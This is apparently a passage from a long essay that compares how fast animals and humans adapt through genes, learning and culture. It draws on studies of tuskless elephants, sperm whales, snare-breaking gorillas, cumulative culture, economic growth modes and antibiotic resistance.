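Tusklessness protects a female from poachers, but its pattern of inheritance suggests that it comes from a dominant gene variant on the X chromosome that kills males before birth. A tuskless mother carries one copy and passes it to half of her offspring, so half of her daughters are tuskless and half of her sons, or a quarter of all her offspring, die. This fits the finding that about two-thirds of the surviving offspring of tuskless mothers were female.

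The same genetics limits how far the response can go. Even if every mother in Gorongosa were tuskless, about half of their daughters and all of their surviving sons would still grow tusks. About a third of females born since the war are tuskless. Elephants use their tusks to dig and strip bark, so those without them have to feed differently.

Elephant tusks in Kenya became shorter after heavy poaching. Chiyo, Obanda and Korir (2015), in *Illegal tusk harvest and the decline of tusk size*, compared elephants culled in 1966–1968 with elephants measured in 2005–2013. Poaching peaked between those periods, and some protected areas in East Africa lost 50 to 90% of their elephants. Elephants born during the recovery of the 1990s had shorter tusks than culled elephants of the same shoulder height, by about 21% in males and 27% in females. The two samples came partly from different places, but tusks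 were also shorter in the one area that allowed a direct comparison, by 12% in males and 21% in females. Females in the same family group tended to have similar tusks, which suggests that tusk size is inherited, though shared living conditions could have the same effect.

In both countries, the population's traits changed quickly because so many animals died. Pelletier and Coltman describe this as the demographic cost of selection. A human population can learn to use a vaccine or a new weapon without such deaths, because the people who lack it can adopt it.

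### What generation time means for gorillas

In *Generation times in wild chimpanzees and gorillas suggest earlier divergence times*, Langergraber, Prüfer and colleagues (2012) used genetic tests of parentage to find that the average age of wild gorilla parents was about 19 years. That figure comes from mountain gorillas, as do most data on wild gorillas. According to *Evolutionary Demography*, a survey of the great apes, those data come mainly from a single population at one extreme of gorilla habitat, so other gorillas may breed at a somewhat different pace.

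Europeans first described the mountain gorilla in 1902, little more than six gorilla generations ago. If gorillas had evolved as fast as the rams on Ram Mountain since then, they would have changed by about 0.75 standard deviations, which in human height would be about five centimetres. At the 2 to 4% of a standard deviation per generation that Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable, the change would be at most a third of that. Pelletier and Coltman note that evolution takes about 25 generations to rescue laboratory yeast populations from a lethal change in conditions. Twenty-five gorilla generations take almost 500 years, and yeast have the advantage of vastly larger populations.

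The speed-based reading of the gorilla analogy is right that gorillas adapt slowly through their genes, but humans adapt no faster this way. A gorilla generation lasts 19 years, which is at the short end of the range for great apes and humans, so gorillas would adapt slightly faster if both species could adapt only through their genes. Any advantage in speed that humans have must come from learning, culture and institutions.

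### Learning within a lifetime

DeLong and colleagues compared how fast traits and population sizes change, but they left out flexible behaviour. Animals that learn can respond long before natural selection has had time to act. A striking example comes from the logbooks of nineteenth-century whalers.

Whitehead, Smith and Rendell (2021), in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, studied digitised records of American voyages in the North Pacific. Within a few years of whalers' arrival in a region, their success rate at harpooning the whales they met fell by about 58%. A sperm whale generation lasts decades, so genetic change can't explain the drop. The researchers considered whether the first whalers had been more skilled, but the same crews did no better than others elsewhere. They also calculated that killing the easiest whales first would not have reduced success so quickly.

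Learning is the most likely explanation for the decline in whalers' success. Sperm whales traditionally defended themselves against killer whales by gathering at the surface, which made them easy targets for whalers. Whalers reported that the whales later fled upwind, where sailing ships struggled to follow. Sperm whales live in family units that often meet and travel together, and in Whitehead and colleagues' model, units with no experience of whalers learned from units that had survived an attack. The model fits the speed of the decline, but the evidence for social learning is indirect because nobody recorded one whale copying another.

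Moose can relearn to fear predators that return after a long absence. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001), in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, studied places in North America and Scandinavia where wolves and bears were returning after 50 to 130 years. Moose there had lost much of their fear, and in Scandinavia, brown bears killed unusually many adult moose along the edge of the bears' expanding range. But in the Yellowstone region, mothers that lost a calf to wolves became highly sensitive to wolf howls, and moose adjusted within a single generation.

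Each of these mothers seems to have learned by losing a calf of her own. Animals often lose their wariness when danger goes away. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* (2020), an analysis of many earlier studies, found that defences against predators declined rapidly among animals in towns, in captivity and under domestication. In domesticated animals, these defences reached their lowest point after about 30 generations. Animals may therefore have to learn about a threat from the beginning if it returns after a long absence, whereas people can read about it.

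Many mammals respond to people by shifting more of their activity to the night. *The influence of human disturbance on wildlife nocturnality* (Gaynor et al., 2018) combined 76 studies of 62 mammal species. On average, the share of activity at night was 1.36 times as high where people disturbed the animals more. An animal that would otherwise split its active hours evenly between day and night would spend about 68% of them at night. Animals shifted in response to hikers as well as hunters, so many were avoiding people who posed no danger. The comparison does not show how long the change took or whether animals learned it from each other. Being active at night can help animals share a landscape with people, but an animal adapted to daylight may find less food then and meet different predators.

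A fast response can also be the wrong one. In *Hunters select for behavioral traits in a large carnivore*, Leclerc, Zedrosser and colleagues (2019) tracked brown bears in Sweden with GPS collars between 2003 and 2016. In late summer, bears become more active by day as they fatten up for winter. When the hunting season opened, this trend stopped and then reversed, so the bears responded within weeks. Yet the males that lived longest were more active during legal hunting hours, possibly because active bears get away from dogs sooner. Leclerc and colleagues conclude that becoming more nocturnal may not have helped. Their data show no sign that bears learned this response from other bears, and cubs have little chance to learn from a hunt because Swedish law protects mothers with young.

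### Gorillas and snares

In Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park, hunters set snares for antelope by tying a noose to a bent branch and holding the branch down with a stick. When an animal disturbs the stick, the branch springs up and the noose tightens. Adult gorillas can usually pull free, but young ones can die. In July 2012, field staff of the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, which monitors the park's gorillas, reported that a tracker had gone to dismantle a snare when an adult male grunted at him to stay back. Two gorillas about four years old then ran up. One jumped on the branch and broke it, and the other freed the noose. The two then destroyed a second snare, which the tracker had not noticed, with the help of an older youngster.

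A snare had killed an infant from the same group a few days earlier. The young gorillas may have worked out the danger from that death, or they may have watched an adult deal with snares before. One episode isn't enough to tell which. The evidence for a tradition is better among chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea. *Deactivation of snares by wild chimpanzees* (Ohashi and Matsuzawa, 2011) describes six attempts by five males to disarm snares, two of them successful. Snare injuries are rare at Bossou even though hunters set many snares nearby, and Ohashi and Matsuzawa suggest that the chimpanzees pass the behaviour down within the group.

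This evidence suggests that gorillas can counter some human devices without evolving new defenses. They dealt with two snares in a few minutes. But hunters can set another snare almost as quickly, and trackers on daily patrols remove most of the snares in the park. Even if gorillas learned to destroy every simple snare they found, hunters could switch to wire or guns.

### Do animal traditions accumulate?

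Two experiments published in 2024 undermined an influential argument that only humans have cumulative culture, in which people improve on the techniques they inherit. Many researchers had long believed this. The argument was that apes copy only behaviour that each could have invented alone, so their traditions never exceed what a single clever ape can do.

Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box of sugar water that took two steps to open. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one, and the first step brought no reward. Colonies that had the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The experimenters trained some demonstrator bees by rewarding the first step too, then removed that reward. Of 15 bees that spent time with a demonstrator, five learned the whole sequence.

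*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (Van Leeuwen et al., 2024) reports an experiment at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed it in three months. The experimenters then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the technique.

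But in both experiments, people invented the technique. The results show that bees and chimpanzees can learn a skill they did not work out for themselves, but not how often wild animals invent such skills and then improve them. Field evidence suggests that chimpanzees rarely do. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cultures* (Gunasekaram et al., 2024) compared genetic records of past migration with tool use across Africa. Populations with old migration links were more likely to share complex techniques, such as using one tool to open a termite nest and another to fish for the insects. This pattern is expected if chimpanzees seldom invent such techniques and females carry them when they move to new groups.

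Homing pigeons provide the clearest example of step-by-step improvement in animals. In *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups* (2017), Sasaki and Biro flew pigeons home in pairs and regularly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. Over five generations, the routes became straighter than those of birds that flew alone or always with the same partner. The best possible route is a straight line, however, so birds already close to it have little left to improve.

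Morgan and Feldman (2024) think that most animal traditions have a ceiling of this kind. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, they accept that several other species build on inherited behaviour, but argue that people differ because there is no obvious limit to what they can add. A route home can only get straighter, whereas a metal knife can be used to make other tools, which make possible things that nobody had in mind when the first knife was forged. If Morgan and Feldman are right, people differ from other animals most in how far their traditions can develop, though speed would still determine how soon people get to each new invention.

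### The second round

In one respect, sperm whales adapted faster than the people hunting them. The whales learned to evade open boats within a few years, while whalers took about forty years from the opening of the North Pacific hunt around 1820 to combine steam-powered boats with explosive harpoons. This combination made fleeing upwind almost useless, and the whales had no other response to it. Twentieth-century whalers killed far more sperm whales than the sailing ships had. The whalers had been able to use the steam engine, which other people had developed for mines and mills.

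This fits poorly with the claim that animals lose because they adapt slowly. Some animals respond to a particular method of attack within weeks or years, as fast as many human responses. Genetic change is slow in long-lived species unless a useful variant is already common, and when it is fast, that is usually because people have killed most of the population. Other responses seem impossible for animals however long they have. No known animal tradition lets animals disarm hunters in general, bargain with them or change the rules they hunt by. If gorillas could learn to break each new type of snare in a single day, fewer would die in snares, but people would still decide whether to cut down the forest.

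## How fast human culture and technology change

The main advantage of culture as a way of adapting is that people can use solutions they didn't find themselves. The whalers who finally overcame the sperm whales' defences, for example, used an engine that other people had built for other purposes. When researchers measured the speed of cultural and genetic change, they found that culture's advantage is small over a year and grows over centuries. They had long assumed that using other people's solutions made culture much faster.

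### Why culture can outrun genes

Perreault gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster than genes. The first is guided variation. Mutations arise regardless of what an animal needs, but people who alter a tool are usually trying to improve it, and they can teach the improved version to others. The second is that culture spreads by more routes. Genes pass only from parents to offspring, so a useful variant takes generations to become common. People also learn from unrelated elders and from peers, so a technique can spread through a population like an epidemic. Some animals share this second advantage. Minnows, for example, learn to recognise predators from one another, according to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*.

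*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how Inuit hunters in West Greenland adapted their kayaks to firearms. At first they could not shoot from a kayak, because it veered off course before they could pick up the gun and aim. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a prominent hunter, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. He then fastened a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, copying the rudders of European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but some younger hunters imitated him. Their plates were even cruder, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept the kayak straight enough for shooting, and over the next fifty years hunters gradually improved them into the modern kayak keel. Reimer had been working on the right problem, but the decisive step was an accident, and it mattered only because other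 hunters were copying him.

Culture can also save a population that genetic change would be too slow to save. Fogarty and Kandler (2020), in *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation*, modelled 1,000 people whose surroundings suddenly become more dangerous. The old way of living now raises a person's risk of death by a fraction r, and a new technique, which only one person has at first, lowers it by a fraction q. Each newborn copies the technique of someone already alive. The population shrinks at first, but on average it starts to grow again once the share of people using the new technique exceeds

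r / (q + r)

With r = 0.003 and q = 0.005, that share is 37.5%. If newborns prefer to copy people who have the better technique, the population reaches that share sooner and may survive where it would otherwise die out. Even a technique too weak to stop the decline can slow it, which gives helpful genes more time to spread. The model probably understates how fast real cultures change, because its adults never switch techniques.

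The history of human adaptation to cold fits this pattern. Fogarty and Kandler cite evidence that people began to rely on warm clothing when they moved into Europe 500,000 to 600,000 years ago, while at least some important genetic adaptations to cold became common there only 3,000 to 8,000 years ago. That gap overstates the delay, because Europeans today descend mainly from people who left Africa much later. But by Boyd and colleagues' dates, these later arrivals were living as far north as Moscow 40,000 years ago, so they survived the cold for more than 30,000 years before those genes became common.

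### What slows culture down

Copying preserves old methods as well as spreading new ones. Perreault points out that people who depart from their group's norms may face punishment, and that many prefer to do what most others do. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia kept using microliths (small stone blades) for more than 3,000 years. Methods may last because they work well, but conformity can also keep a bad method in use. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* calls this "cultural inertia". Traditions that offspring learn from their parents can be very stable, while those that spread among individuals of similar age can change quickly.

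Cultures can also lose technology. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated population in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears, but nobody knew how to make them. They could no longer hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char in their streams. Their numbers fell for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how to make the tools again. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once and their population grew.

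Tasmanians also lost some of their more complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. A common explanation is that a small population has fewer experts to learn from and is more likely to lose them all, but researchers still dispute how much population size matters. Contact between groups may matter more. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, cite an estimate that a male chimpanzee can watch about 20 other adult males use tools during his life, while a hunter-gatherer can watch more than 300 men. They add that dominance hierarchies make it hard for a low-ranking chimpanzee to watch an expert up close, whereas hunter-gatherers often visit other camps and let children mix freely with unrelated adults.

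Better communication seems to speed up change in modern settings too. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measured how much the popularity of different opening moves shifted each year. The shifts grew steadily after the internet arrived, peaked briefly after the program AlphaGo beat a top human player, and have since become smaller.

### Arrowheads and animal bodies

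Perreault's 2012 study was the first systematic comparison of cultural and biological rates of change. He collected 573 cultural rates from the archaeological literature, mostly from North America, for measurements such as arrowhead length, pot thickness, pit house depth and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of wild and fossil animals, leaving out populations that people had disturbed. The table compares the two groups over equal time intervals because rates look higher when measured over shorter periods.

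| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Total change, animals | Total change, artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About one month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 6% | 42% |

Artefacts change about 50% faster than animals over one year and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. In Perreault's fit, the ratio of their rates rises by a little more than half each time the interval becomes ten times longer. Plasticity may explain part of this increase, because it would raise the animals' rates mainly over short intervals.

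These figures include many short-lived animals. Perreault therefore also calculated change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years, and found that culture was faster at every interval. He concludes that culture lets humans change at a pace otherwise possible only for short-lived species, while keeping the large brains and long childhoods of a long-lived species.

The data probably miss some of the fastest cultural change. If the pottery at a site changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the residents adopted a new style or newcomers replaced them, and they may not be able to connect the old pots with the new ones.

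A more serious limitation for the gorilla analogy is that the data measure the size of artefacts, not success against an opponent. A longer arrowhead might kill more deer, or it might just be fashionable. If hunters switch from arrows to rifles, measurements of arrowheads will not capture the improvement. The study therefore shows that culture changes faster than animal bodies, but not how much faster people solve new problems. Perreault also leaves open whether norms and political institutions change at the same pace as tools.

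### Pop songs and moths

A later study seemed to contradict this result. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, Lambert and colleagues (2020) measured change in 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels, and compared them with well-known records of evolution in Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. The cultural products changed at about the same pace as the animals.

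The evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi, a member of the team, attributes this to people's love of the familiar. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts, so the charts can change a lot from year to year but little over fifty years.

Perreault replied in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals in the study have generations of about a year. He thinks culture should be compared with the evolution expected in a species that reproduces as slowly as humans do. If songs change as fast as moths, they change far faster than human bodies. Leroi accepts that even the slowest cultural products changed faster than human biology, but he thinks the comparison with moths is fair because a song takes roughly a year to inspire another.

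Perreault's comparison is the relevant one for gorillas, whose generations last about 19 years. Even if moths evolve as fast as pop music changes, it doesn't follow that apes do. Leroi's team also chose animals that biologists had studied in the hope of seeing evolution happen, so their rates of evolution are close to the upper limit for biological change.

The medical articles show why these measures are weak evidence about adaptation. The journal's general topics changed slowly over five decades, but Inside Science notes that medical treatments developed rapidly during the same period. A doctor in 2008 might have written about the same disease as a doctor in 1960 but been much better at treating it. The study also left out computers and phones because the team lacked the data. Leroi expects they evolve very fast compared with animals.

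### The cultural niche

Boyd and colleagues wrote *The cultural niche* partly to answer Pinker's view that people adapt quickly by reasoning out new methods. They accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out how to live in even one of the places where humans live.

The main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada. To survive a winter there, a person needs clothing made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewn with needles finer than the thread. A snow house needs a long, low entrance to keep the heat in. There are no trees for firewood, so people burn seal fat in carved stone lamps. To hunt the seals, they find breathing holes in the ice and wait beside them with a harpoon. The only wood for bows is driftwood, which breaks easily, so bowmakers bind the back with a web of sinew.

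European explorers have unintentionally tested whether intelligence can replace this knowledge. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The sailors were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to learn to live there, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and his whole crew survived.

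The two expeditions also differed in size, with more than a hundred men to feed on Franklin's and six on Amundsen's, and lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's crew. But Boyd and colleagues say that explorers have been in similar situations many times, and that those who survived often did so because local people helped them. The loss of kayaks among the Polar Inuit is further evidence, because the survivors of the epidemic knew Arctic life well and still could not reinvent a boat they remembered.

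Defenders of the cognitive niche also give social learning a role, because once one person works out a solution, others can copy it with less effort. Boyd and colleagues reply that if copying only saved effort, it would not make a population any better at adapting. Suppose conditions keep changing. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have worked out what to do now, so they get good information with little effort and become more common. As their numbers grow, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is more likely to be out of date. Copying stops spreading when the harm from outdated information cancels out the effort saved. At that point copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, who do no better than before, so the population has gained nothing.

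For culture to help, copying also has to improve what the population knows. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this can happen:

- People can rely on their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't.
- They can start from an inherited design and make small changes. If a bow is not yet as good as it could be, about half of all small random changes will improve it, whereas a big random change will usually make it worse.
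- They can copy whoever is most successful without knowing the reason. Someone who combines the best bowmaker's design with the best hunter's way of binding sinew may end up with a better bow than either, without having invented anything.

People often follow useful practices that they don't understand. In Fiji, taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that often contain toxins, but the women give quite different explanations for the taboos. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and that people make safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Careless preparation can leave too little poison to taste but enough to cause serious harm over many years, so a clever cook who skipped the seemingly pointless steps would have no warning. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy even the unnecessary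 steps of a demonstration, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. Copying every step is a less efficient way to open the box, but it is safer when learning something like preparing manioc.

If Boyd and colleagues are right, human adaptation is fast mainly because people share knowledge and many people add to it, and less because of each person's reasoning. That would make speed a more serious rival to individual intelligence. Their account also makes human adaptation look slower than Pinker suggests, because a population may need generations to develop a good bow or a safe recipe. Once the knowledge exists, though, others can learn it quickly. Amundsen learned in two winters much of what the Netsilik and their ancestors had taken centuries to develop.

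Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so comparing them can show only that a human brain is not enough to survive in the Arctic. The comparison doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant, since a gorilla that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka.

### The long slow start

Stone tools changed very little for most of the time that human ancestors have made them. According to Migliano and Vinicius, the oldest known tools are 3.3 million years old, and the simple flakes and cores of the Oldowan industry appeared about 2.6 million years ago. Handaxes followed about 1.76 million years ago, and the next innovation they list in how people made them did not come until some 900,000 years ago.

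Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, studied this history by counting the steps needed to make each kind of tool. They also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, in tools made by people who had never made stone tools before, and in experiments where stones were struck at random, to find out how complex a tool can be without cumulative culture. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmakers used 1 to 6 steps until about 1.8 million years ago, which is within the range possible without cumulative culture. From then until about 600,000 years ago they used 4 to 7 steps, and the top of that range is slightly above what is possible without cumulative culture. After that the number rose quickly, to between 5 and 18.

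The researchers conclude that people began to depend on cumulative culture around 600,000 years ago. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* suggests one reason for the slow start. If each toolmaker could rediscover the basic technique alone, no one needed to pass on improvements, so none built up. Other archaeologists think that cumulative culture is as old as the Oldowan. The record is also incomplete because wood and hide rarely survive. Extra steps in making a tool do not necessarily make it more useful.

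Once people had several techniques, they could combine them. Migliano and Vinicius describe workshops in Africa, about 100,000 years old, where people made ochre pigment with techniques that had appeared at very different times. Controlled fire is at least 780,000 years old, pigment use about 315,000 and shellfish gathering about 164,000. Each new technique gives people more combinations to try, which may help explain why technology later changed so much faster.

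Toolmakers could go hundreds of thousands of years without making clearly better tools, which is a problem for any claim that culture is fast by nature. This long stasis doesn't settle whether shared knowledge or intelligence later sped up change, because the two grew together. Boyd and colleagues note that human brains grew rapidly over the last 500,000 years, and suggest that a larger stock of useful knowledge favoured brains that could store and use it. Pinker could argue the reverse, that larger brains made complex tools possible.

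### Growth from foraging to industry

For the past two million years as a whole, the best-known estimates of how much human change has sped up come from economics. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, which he measured by the number of people it could support at subsistence level. He treated history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. His preferred model has three:

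| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the model that Bostrom quotes, each mode of growth is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it, and the economy doubles every 6.3 years once a long transition from farming to industry is complete. The economy has never doubled that quickly. According to Open Philanthropy, world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Hanson's alternative model, which fits the data almost as well, has doubling times of 230,000 years for foraging and 860 for farming, followed by 58 years from 1730 and 15 years from 1903. In that model, modern growth is still about 60 times as fast as growth under farming, compared with 144 times in the model that Bostrom quotes.

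The earliest doubling time is the least certain. For the whole period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million some 750,000 years ago. In *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". For most of history, output figures are really population estimates, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Population can grow because people settle empty land, without learning to do anything better.

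Economists also disagree about whether growth came in separate modes at all. It may instead have accelerated continuously, with the growth rate rising as the economy got bigger:

growth rate = s × (output)ᴮ

Here s is a constant, and if B is zero, growth stays at a fixed rate. In the online discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had fitted such a model estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, which means that the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles. But when fitted only to data up to 1700, the model gave about a 10% chance of output reaching the level it actually reached by 1820. The researcher therefore accepts that growth may have come in bursts, but thinks the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may be no more informative than verbal argument.

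On either view, human productive capacity grows much faster now than it did under farming. Hanson tentatively links the latest speedup to how people share knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took roughly a century to double. Farmers mostly got new seeds and tools from nearby places, whereas scientists could read about the work of specialists anywhere.

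## Cases that separate speed from intelligence

The spread of farming, science and industry increased human population, knowledge and speed of adaptation together, so we can't tell from it which of them gave people power over gorillas. Other cases are more useful because they separate these factors.

Four explanations of human dominance make partly different predictions about them. More than one could be right, but each on its own suggests roughly the following:

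| Explanation | Germs and pests that evolve fast | People 50,000 years ago | Large animals that meet human hunters | Chimpanzees and leopards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | People control them easily | As powerful as people today | Similar losses everywhere | Chimpanzees in control |
| Cumulative culture | People control them once they know enough | Much weaker than people today | Losses follow better weapons | Neither in control |
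| Numbers and coordination | People control them by acting together | Much weaker than people today | Losses follow human population | Chimpanzees safe in groups |
| Adaptation speed | People struggle to control them | Much weaker than people today | Worst losses where animals had least time to adapt | Neither in control |

### Fast evolution without intelligence

Bacteria and insects often evolve resistance to a new chemical within a few years, even though they can't plan a response to it. The dates below for antibiotics come from CDC's *About Antibiotic Resistance*, those for bed bugs from *Insecticide resistance and resistance mechanisms in bed bugs*, and those for ticks from *Acaricides Resistance in Ticks*.

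| Chemical | Target | Introduced | Resistance reported | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methicillin | *Staphylococcus aureus* | 1960 | 1960 | Under 1 |
| Daptomycin | Methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* | 2003 | 2004 | 1 |
| Pyrethroids | Cattle ticks | 1977 | 1979 | 2 |
| Cefotaxime | *E. coli* | 1980 | 1983 | 3 |
| DDT | Bed bugs | 1942 | 1947 | 5 |
| Imipenem | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 1985 | 1996 | 11 |
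| Ciprofloxacin | Gonorrhoea | 1987 | 2007 | 20 |
| Fipronil | Cattle ticks | 1987 | 2007 | 20 |

The shortest of these times are misleading. Scientific American reports that Catriona Harkins and colleagues traced the gene for methicillin resistance to the mid-1940s, about 15 years before the drug went on sale. Heavy use of penicillin had favoured the gene. As with Gorongosa's tuskless elephants, the useful variant existed before the threat. A drug can also keep working after the first report of resistance. Penicillin resistance appeared in hospitals within a few years of the drug's introduction in 1943, but took about two decades to reach 80% of hospital samples of *S. aureus*, according to *Structure of the Scientific Community Modelling the Evolution of Resistance*.

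*Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (Baym, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which *E. coli* evolved antibiotic resistance from scratch. The bacteria grew in a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, divided into bands. The outer bands contained no antibiotic, and the dose then rose tenfold from band to band towards the centre, up to 3,000 times the dose of trimethoprim that normally stops *E. coli*. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose they could not survive. Then a mutant that could tolerate the next band moved into it, its descendants spread, and the process repeated. They overran the centre in 10 days, and mutants sampled there withstood 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as their ancestors had. With ciprofloxacin, another antibiotic, the bacteria took 12 days and became 100,000 times as resistant.

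When the researchers put the highest dose directly beside the drug-free band, partly resistant mutants appeared at the boundary, but their descendants got no further. The bacteria did get through when a band with a moderate dose lay in between, though a stronger dose there held them back. Some lineages had a damaged gene for correcting copying errors, so they mutated much faster than the rest. They reached the highest dose at about the same time as the others, probably because most of their extra mutations were useless.

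Outside the laboratory, people are struggling to keep up with resistant bacteria. About one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide resisted antibiotics in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that resistance rose for more than 40% of the antibiotics WHO monitored between 2018 and 2023. Health agencies had aimed for a 5% fall in infections with resistant *Klebsiella*, a common hospital bacterium, but these infections rose by an estimated 72% from 2019 to 2025, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026).

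New drugs arrive slowly by comparison. In *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development*, Stennett, Back and Race (2022) traced the history of all 38 classes of antibiotics in clinical use and found that researchers were discovering new classes at the lowest rate since the first one in 1909. Two of the classes approved this century were discovered 36 and 56 years before their approval. Pesticide makers were also slow to deal with resistance. At first they mostly switched to another insecticide, often one from the same chemical class. According to *Insecticide resistance management and industry* (Sparks, Storer and colleagues, 2021), the companies set up a joint committee on the problem in 1984, almost forty years after bed bugs and houseflies began to survive DDT.

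### What fast evolution gains

Bacteria and insects have survived human efforts to kill them, although humans are far more intelligent. This is hard to explain if individual intelligence decides every contest. More than 50 species of *Anopheles*, the mosquitoes that carry malaria, have developed some resistance to DDT. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* links insecticide resistance to the collapse of the campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1960s.

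But none of this gives mosquitoes or bacteria the kind of control over people that people have over the fate of gorillas. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* cites a global analysis that attributed an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to antibiotic resistance. That analysis also found that deaths connected with resistance had more than halved among children under five since 1990, mainly because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care. People had found ways to protect children that didn't depend on better antibiotics. Bacteria can't switch approach in this way and can only evolve in response to what people do.

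Fast evolution doesn't guarantee survival either. People eradicated smallpox with a vaccine, and they can often beat fast evolvers by using several drugs together. *Short‐ and long‐term evolution in our arms race with cancer* (Rosenheim, 2018) explains why with an example from tumours. Suppose one cancer cell in 100,000 can survive a certain drug. A tumour of 100 million cells then contains about a thousand survivors, and the cancer returns. If a second drug works independently and also spares one cell in 100,000, only one cell in ten billion should survive both. The chance that the tumour contains even one such cell is then about 1%.

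The same method works against tuberculosis and HIV. HIV evolves very fast. In Harvard Magazine's *Exploding Evolution* (2001), the biologist Stephen Palumbi compares the differences it can develop in one year to those between humans and chimpanzees. Like the missing middle band on the plate of bacteria, a drug combination makes the first step too big for the virus, so a mutation that defeats only one drug is of little use. Doctors can choose the combination in advance because they know how resistance arises.

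Some antibiotics are hard for bacteria to resist even when used alone. Stennett and colleagues give the example of tyrothricin, a mixture that damages bacteria in several ways at once. Decades of use on the skin have produced no known resistance in patients. Another example is vancomycin, which binds to a part of the cell wall that no single gene encodes, so a simple mutation can't alter it. Disease-causing bacteria became resistant only by acquiring genes from the microbes that make such drugs. Crops that carry insecticidal proteins have also remained fairly effective. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* reports that pests had developed resistance of practical importance in 26 of 73 cases after the first 25 years of planting.

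Rosenheim adds that adapting quickly helps less when the adaptations are later lost. A tumour may evolve resistance within months, but the resistance disappears when the patient dies and the next patient's tumour has to evolve it again, whereas medical knowledge carries over between patients. Rosenheim calls human cultural adaptations permanent, which is too strong given that the Polar Inuit lost the knowledge of how to build kayaks, but these adaptations last far longer than a tumour's. Bacteria keep their adaptations, and Rosenheim is much less confident that people will stay ahead of bacteria.

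### The same brains 50,000 years apart

People who lived 50,000 years ago probably had much the same mental abilities as people today. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and Europeans separated around that time, and their descendants learn modern technology equally well, so the abilities it requires were probably present before the split.

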